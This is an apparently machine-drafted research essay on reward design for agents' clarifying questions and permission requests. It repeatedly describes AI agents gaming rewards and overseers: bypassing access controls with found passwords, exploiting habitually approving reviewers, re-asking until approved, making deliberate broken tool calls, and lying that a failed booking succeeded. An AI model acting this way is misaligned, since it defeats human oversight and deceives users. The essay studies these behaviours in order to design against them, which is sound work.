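The ambiguity bonus mainly taught the model to ask, and the reward for information gain made its questions more useful. But the best-scoring version still asked many unnecessary questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About 60% of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

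The same rewards made a different model, Gemma-2-9B, much more selective. It asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, or 130 necessary interruptions and 26 unnecessary ones. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward that worked well for one model will make another equally selective.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewarded four qualities in questions about incomplete software bug reports. Questions had to avoid asking for facts already in the report, avoid stock wording, ask for information the user was likely to have, and target details that most affected the agent's success. A model scored each set of questions.

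Rewarding only some of these qualities let the model take shortcuts. Without a penalty for redundancy, it could ask for facts the report already stated. For example, if the report said that a build failed with exit code 1, the model could ask for the exit code. That question is relevant and easy to answer, but useless. The model could also reuse general questions about software versions, which scored well on many reports.

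The trained model wrote questions for a separate coding agent, which then tried to fix 250 bugs. The model asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug, and the agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs. When GPT-5 wrote the questions, it asked 5.1 per bug and the agent fixed 35.6%. That is a difference of only three bugs, so the main benefit was fewer questions. When the researchers removed the reward for questions that users could answer, the agent fixed 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% it fixed with no questions.

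Other methods train models without scoring each question's usefulness. As Li and colleagues describe them, STaR-GATE trains a model on its own successful conversations, while ACT trains it on comparisons between better and worse decisions to ask or answer. A third method, SGP, lets developers control how often a model asks by setting the penalty for each question.

### Charges, caps and scores

Developers can discourage excessive questions by penalizing each one, setting a hard cap, or using a score based on precision and recall, but each method leaves a different loophole.

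| Method | What it prevents | How an agent can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per question | Questions that are unlikely to help | Put several questions in one message, or guess when a guess earns more |
| Hard cap | More than a fixed number of questions | Put several questions in one message, or use the full allowance on weak questions |
| Ask-F1 | Both constant asking and constant guessing | Rephrase a question that has already worked |

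A penalty for each question is easy to interpret if the agent also gets one point for completing the task. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent should ask only when the answer would raise its chance of success by more than five percentage points. It is harder to decide how much task success is worth giving up to avoid one interruption. If the penalty is too high, the agent learns to guess when it should ask.

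A cap on questions works without a penalty for each one, and it holds even if training fails. But the agent has no reason to limit its questions below the cap unless the developer also penalizes them. PACT uses both a penalty and a daily cap. An agent can also use up its questions too early. Most of the gaps in HiL-Bench appear during the work, and an agent that has already reached its cap can't ask about them.

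Agents in the earlier interruption-budget experiments often combined questions. HiL-Bench limits the benefit of doing so by matching each question to at most one gap and rejecting overly broad questions.

An agent can also inflate its Ask-F1 by repeating a question that already worked. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks ten questions, three of which each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 30%, its recall is 60% and its Ask-F1 is 40%. If it then rephrases one of the successful questions ten times, 13 of its 20 questions target a gap. By the published formula, its Ask-F1 rises to 62%, even though it has learned nothing new and has interrupted the user twice as often. HiL-Bench's training reward closes this loophole by penalizing repeated questions.

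A score can also penalize questions more heavily as the agent performs better. He et al. divide a robot's accuracy by one plus the average number of questions it asks per step. Another question therefore raises the score only if it adds more correct steps, on average, than the current score. When the score is 0.4, a question must add more than 0.4 correct steps, and when the score is 0.8, it must add more than 0.8.

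The three methods suit different purposes. A penalty for each question can teach the agent to weigh its questions during training, and a cap can limit the damage if it learns badly. Ask-F1 is better suited to testing, because someone must list the gaps in each task beforehand. The test should count repeated questions as irrelevant and include complete tasks, where the right number of questions is zero.

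### Missing information and permission

All these rewards concern missing information, and their break-even points would be far too high for permission prompts. In the earlier table of common actions, deleting records from a production database had a 1% chance of being unwanted, but an unwanted deletion would lose 10,000 minutes. An agent trained to ask only when that chance is above 15% or 37% would delete the records without asking.

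The main reason is that these rewards don't distinguish between small and large losses. In PACT, for example, wrongly staying silent always earns −1. If it earned −*M* instead, asking would have the higher expected reward when *n* was greater than (1 + *c*) ÷ (2 + *M*). When *c* is 0.1, that threshold is 37% if *M* is 1 and about 0.1% if *M* is 1,000. A reward for asking permission needs a penalty for wrongly staying silent that grows with the possible harm.

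The simulated users are also more helpful than real ones. In PACT, asking replaces the robot's guess with the person's true intention. AskBench's simulated users know the missing details and are told to answer whatever the model asks. Neither simulation is designed to include users who misread a question, pick the first option to dismiss it, or leave it unanswered.

To test the effect of less reliable answers, Li and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a smaller model, whose answers matched the user's intention in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model they were training then learned to ask questions on 46.2% of ambiguous requests, down from 87.3%. Asking less makes sense if the answers are usually wrong, but a model trained this way may also ask too little when users answer reliably.

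A reward could take the reliability of answers into account. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, does this for a model that can hand a task to a stronger one. In the simplest case, it should do so when its own chance of success is below

*q* − *G* ÷ *L*,

where *q* is the stronger model's chance of success, *G* is the cost of handing over the task and *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. If *G* is 5% of *L* and the stronger model is right 95% of the time, the weaker one should hand over the task whenever its own chance is below 90%. If the stronger model is right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 55%.

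## Accounting for habitual approval in the reward

Suppose an agent is preparing a sales report, and the company's access controls block it from the customer database. It can stop and report the problem, ask for access, or try a workaround, such as logging in with a password it found in an old script. The training reward shapes which option the agent learns to prefer. If reviewers approve by habit, the agent can learn to prefer the wrong option from a reward that works with careful reviewers.

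### Why approval is a weak label

The simplest reward gives one point for a request the reviewer approves and nothing for one the reviewer refuses. Suppose 5% of an agent's requests are improper, meaning they go beyond what the task calls for or what the user would allow. Suppose also that reviewers catch 13.6% of these, as the testers in Anthropic's seeded test did, and wrongly refuse 2% of proper requests.

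Out of 10,000 requests, 500 are improper, and reviewers approve 432 of them. They also approve 9,310 of the 9,500 proper ones. So 432 of the 9,742 approved requests, or 4.4%, are improper, only slightly less than the 5% among all requests. If reviewers caught 90% of improper requests, 0.5% of approved requests would be improper.

Refusals are an even worse guide to whether the agent should have asked. The reviewers refuse 68 improper requests and 190 proper ones, so nearly three-quarters of refusals penalize the agent for a request it was right to make.

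Better prompts make a user's approval a more accurate label. In an experiment described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with one that set out the consequences. With the second prompt, they also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. The table applies these rates to an agent whose requests are improper 5% of the time.

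| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrong refusals | Improper share of approved requests | Gap in approval between proper and improper requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate from Anthropic's test, assumed wrong refusals | 13.6% | 2% | 4.4% | 11.6 points |
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 36.7 points |
| Prompt that sets out consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.5% | 61.7 points |
| Careful reviewers (assumed) | 90% | 2% | 0.5% | 88.0 points |

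Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so its participants were probably more alert than people at work.

The last column shows how strongly the reward discourages improper requests. With the reviewers in the first row, a proper request receives 0.98 points on average and an improper one 0.864. An improper request therefore gives the agent a higher total reward than a proper one whenever the access it gains adds more than 0.116 points to the rest of the agent's reward.

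The label can also get worse during training. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed agent-written code. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve, and the paper's analysis of their comments suggested habituation more than well-founded trust. A developer who trains on such approvals could mistake the reviewers' fading attention for progress by the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the same warning about people who disagree with an agent less and less often.

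### Grading requests against the task

The grade should depend on what the task authorised, not on whether the reviewer approves the request. For each training task, the designer can sort the actions an agent might attempt into those the task plainly authorises, those that need permission, and those the user has ruled out or the task doesn't need. A request is proper if it concerns an action that needs permission. The reviewer's answer determines only what happens next in the simulation.

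In the benchmark by Qu and colleagues, software does much of the grading. Each scenario has fixed checks for particular forbidden actions, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords. The software records the agent's shell commands and its use of built-in file tools, and compares the files before and after the run. If any check finds a forbidden action, the run counts as overreach, however well the agent completed the task. The researchers tested each scenario with scripted behaviour and kept it only if the overeager script triggered more checks than the cautious one.

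Models overreach less when a request states its limits, so a training set should include tasks that leave the limits unstated. Otherwise a model may learn to follow stated limits without learning to infer what the user would want.

People won't always agree about the limits. In Turan's study, the majority view of the three simulated reviewers matched Turan's own labels only 74% of the time. A designer can reduce this problem by leaving out actions that experts disagree about.

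### What models learn from user approval

Several developers have trained chatbots on signs of user approval, and the results give reason for caution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains one way that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, can go wrong. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the scoring model learns to give those answers higher scores, and training the chatbot on these scores makes it agree more, even with false claims.

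In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for a ChatGPT update that turned out to be sycophantic. The update included other changes too, and the company concluded that the combination had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode therefore doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

Meta's chatbot lets users mark a reply with a "Love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on these reactions alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users give them to only about 0.1% of messages, so each one takes deliberate effort. Approving a permission prompt, however, is often the quickest way to get rid of it, so an approval is probably weaker evidence of what the user thinks than a "Love" reaction.

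Measuring success by approval can hide the problem. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), small assistants trained on simulated users' own ratings satisfied those users more than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores. This shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the users were right to be satisfied.

Older experiments show that a model can learn to deceive users to win their approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on simulated users' ratings. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told of it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

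In another task, the model played a therapist. Even when only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise them and treated the others normally. An agent trained on approvals might likewise learn which reviewers approve everything and send its improper requests to them. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using a model to filter out bad conversations, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiments used simulated users with deliberately exploitable ratings, so they show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would.

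*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) offers the most direct support for grading against the task. It compared an imperfect reward with one that rewarded only correct answers. Under the second, the model became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. However, the model's explanations on a question-answering task were often unconvincing, because the reward covered only the answer. A reward for permission requests should therefore also grade how accurately the agent describes what it wants to do.

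### Why a bonus for asking backfires

Rewarding an agent for every request, to encourage caution, also rewards needless requests. If each request earns a bonus of 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.1, an agent gains three points from 30 needless requests, while finishing the task earns only one. The requests also tire the reviewer. In the earlier example, where the catch rate fell steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, 30 needless prompts would lower it to about 10%. Rewarding only approved requests would hardly help, since reviewers approve nearly all harmless ones.

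A reward can favour asking questions even without an explicit bonus for it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' responses. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses that included edits would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

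Cursor's team also used to discard training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to deliberately make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. Discarding runs that end with an unanswered permission request would create the same loophole.

Needless requests become more dangerous if the agent gains from a tired reviewer. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. An agent rewarded for approvals could learn the same tactic without an attacker by making a series of harmless requests before an improper one.

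### When a charge for asking makes a workaround pay

A charge for each request discourages needless ones, but it also makes asking less attractive than a workaround. Suppose finishing the sales report is worth one point. If the agent asks for the database, the reviewer grants access with probability *g* and the request costs *c*, so asking earns *g* − *c* on average. If it tries a workaround, the trainer detects this with probability *q*, withholds the point and deducts a penalty *P*. The workaround earns (1 − *q*) − *qP* on average, so asking wins only if

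*P* > (1 − *q* − *g* + *c*) ÷ *q*.

Suppose the trainer detects 20% of workarounds and the reviewer grants 60% of requests. With a charge of 0.1, the penalty must exceed 1.5 points. Raising the charge to 0.3, perhaps to protect reviewers from fatigue, raises the required penalty to 2.5. If the trainer raises the charge but leaves the penalty at 2, the workaround becomes the better choice.

A penalty large enough to make the agent ask for approval may still be too small to make it comply with a refusal. After a refusal, the agent has already taken the reward deduction for asking and can gain nothing more from the request. If stopping earns nothing, the workaround has the higher expected reward unless *P* exceeds (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. The table shows the required penalties when reviewers grant 60% of requests.

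| Workarounds detected | Before asking, with a charge of 0.1 | Before asking, with a charge of 0.3 | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 80% | None needed | None needed | 0.25 |

With a 20% detection rate and a charge of 0.1, a penalty of 2 points would teach the agent to ask for access and then get around a refusal.

Credit for stopping and reporting the problem reduces the penalty needed after a refusal. If an honest report earns 0.4 points, the penalty at 20% detection falls from 4 to (1 − 0.2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.2 = 2. The agent shouldn't receive this credit for every refusal, since it could then avoid a hard task by asking for something it expects the reviewer to refuse.

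Habitual approval can hide all of this during training. If simulated reviewers grant 97% of requests, asking earns more reward than the workaround even without a penalty. The agent then asks reliably but gets little practice at accepting a refusal. If a company later refuses 40% of its requests, the agent may resort to workarounds.

Detecting more workarounds is safer than relying on a huge penalty. If the trainer catches only one in 20, a large penalty strongly rewards whatever makes a workaround harder to detect. In a simulated task, the trainer controls the environment and can record every file, login and network request, so detection can be much better than in ordinary use. Some tasks should use checks that don't affect the reward, so the trainer can tell whether the agent has stopped using workarounds or has learned to hide them.

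### A reward that allows for inattention

The table gives one possible reward. Its values are invented and untested, but they show how the parts could fit together.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishes the task without overreach | +1 |
| Accurately reports what it couldn't do after a refusal | +0.4 |
| Requests a permission the task needs and describes the action accurately | +0.1, once per permission, whatever the answer |
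| Makes a permission request that the software requires | −0.02 |
| Asks an optional question | −0.05 |
| Repeats a refused request without new information | −0.1 |
| Requests something improper, even if the reviewer approves | −0.5 |
| Overreaches or uses a workaround, even if the reviewer approves | −3, and no credit for finishing |

An agent that needs the database, gets access and finishes the report earns 1.08 points. If the reviewer refuses and the agent reports the problem, it earns 0.48. If it tries a workaround instead, and the trainer detects 20% of workarounds, it earns 0.2 points on average for the workaround, compared with 0.4 for reporting the problem. As the previous section explained, the penalty of 3 for a detected workaround would have to grow with the possible harm.

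The reward penalizes required requests less than optional questions because the agent can't skip the required ones without a workaround. The small penalty still gives it a reason to work in ways that need fewer permissions. Zhang and colleagues went further and exempted required confirmations from their attention penalty.

The agent earns credit for a well-founded request even if the reviewer refuses it, because the agent couldn't have known the answer. To keep the agent from earning credit just for asking, the trainer lists the permissions each task needs beforehand and gives credit for each only once.

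Repeated requests need a stricter rule, because asking again often works on inattentive reviewers. If each answer is independent, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of improper requests would refuse the same one twice in a row less than 2% of the time. Even a request that reviewers grant only 60% of the time would be approved within three attempts 94% of the time. The first refusal should stay in force, and the trainer should treat access gained only by repeating the request as a workaround. The agent may ask again if something relevant has changed, for example if the reviewer was worried about losing data and the agent has since made a backup.

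Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Simulated reviewers should sometimes do each, so that the agent learns when it may look for another way to reach the goal.

### Simulating reviewers whose attention fades

Even if approval doesn't affect the grade, the simulated reviewers' attention determines which of the agent's mistakes cause harm. An agent that misunderstands a folder's purpose may ask in good faith to delete something valuable. An attentive reviewer would stop it, but an agent trained only with such reviewers could learn to rely on them to catch its mistakes. If the reviewer notices less after each prompt, needless early requests make later mistakes more likely to cause harm, which gives the agent a reason to save its requests for decisions where an answer matters.

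Some reviewers should approve nearly everything, some should start out careful and then tire, and some should refuse often enough for the agent to practise accepting refusals. Tired reviewers should err mainly towards approval, since that is the easy answer to a permission prompt. The agent should also have a count of the requests it has already made, or it can't learn to ration them.

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, built a test environment with some of these features. Over seven to ten simulated days, its simulated users approve, decline or postpone an agent's proposals based on their preferences, earlier decisions and trust in the agent. The environment uses the user's recorded decision to check whether the agent had authority to act.

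That record matters because language models were poor judges of overstepping. When models rated how much a user would trust an agent, their ratings mostly followed how well the agent had done the task and changed little when it had gone further than the user wanted. In a study with 30 participants, however, people's trust fell sharply after a single overstep, even when the result was correct. A trainer who asks a model for an overall impression of a run could therefore reward an agent for overstepping if it did the task well.

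After training, a developer can test the agent with attentive and inattentive reviewers. If it makes more improper requests to the inattentive ones, it has learned to exploit their habitual approval.

### The nearest experiments

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an agent's permission requests against reviewers who approve by habit. Two come close.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained an agent to choose between acting and asking while a reviewer chose between trusting it and checking. If the agent asks but the reviewer trusts it without checking, the action goes ahead unchanged. Both players share a reward that deducts points for unsafe actions, for asking and for checking.

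They trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human reviewer, on 114 tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 new tasks, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the reviewer checked in 99.8% and 2.7%. But the reviewer learned when to check by training with the agent on the same reward, which real users don't do.

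The point values in a simpler version of the game, in which the agent crosses a grid with patches of lava, suggest how inattentive reviewers would change the agent's behavior. The agent loses 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 for asking. If the reviewer always checks and prevents the harm, asking is worthwhile when an action has more than a 0.2% chance of being unsafe. If the reviewer checks 13.6% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1.5%. The agent would therefore learn to ask less, and since its only alternative in this game is to act, it would take risky actions unchecked more often. An agent trained with inattentive reviewers also needs the option of not taking a risky action.

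*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) applies a penalty for oversight only when the agent asks and the person actually checks. If that were the only penalty, asking someone who approves without looking would carry none, and the agent would have no reason to ask less often.

The other experiment, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, did train a program to account for fading attention, but on image classification. The program learned when to classify an image itself and when to pass it to a simulated expert, whose accuracy improved briefly and then declined with workload. In one set of tests, the experts' accuracy started at 70% to 90% and could fall to between 40% and 50%. The program's input included the number of images it had already passed on, and its training included experts with different fatigue patterns. It was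 more accurate than methods that assumed experts' performance was constant, even with fatigue patterns absent from its training.

This suggests that a model can learn to ration a person's attention. But the tired experts chose wrong labels at random, whereas a tired approver mostly errs by approving requests they should refuse. The image program also gained nothing from an expert's mistakes, while an approver's mistake may give an agent the access it requested.

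### Leaving the frequency to software

A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by having the software around the model determine when permission is necessary. With fixed rules like those in the approval gate that Huang and Zhou describe, the agent doesn't control whether a prompt appears, so a badly designed reward can't teach it to skip a required one. A company can also change the rules for one team in an afternoon, without retraining a model.

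Qu and colleagues found that the software an agent runs in greatly affects how often it overreaches. But overreach rates also differed by up to 15.9 percentage points between models running in the same product, so training still matters.

Even if software controls every permission prompt, the agent still chooses which actions to propose, and those choices depend on the model's training. The agent may pick a route that needs ten permissions when another needs one, describe a request misleadingly, or look for a gap in the rules after a refusal. Whether it asks a clarifying question also depends on training, because software can't easily tell when the agent has misunderstood the user.

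Until someone tests a reward against inattentive reviewers, it seems safer to let software decide which actions need permission and use the reward to train the choices left to the agent. The trainer then doesn't need to find a penalty that produces the right number of permission prompts. The small penalty for required requests could even be zero. That would give the agent one less reason to try a workaround, but also less reason to choose a route that needs fewer permissions.
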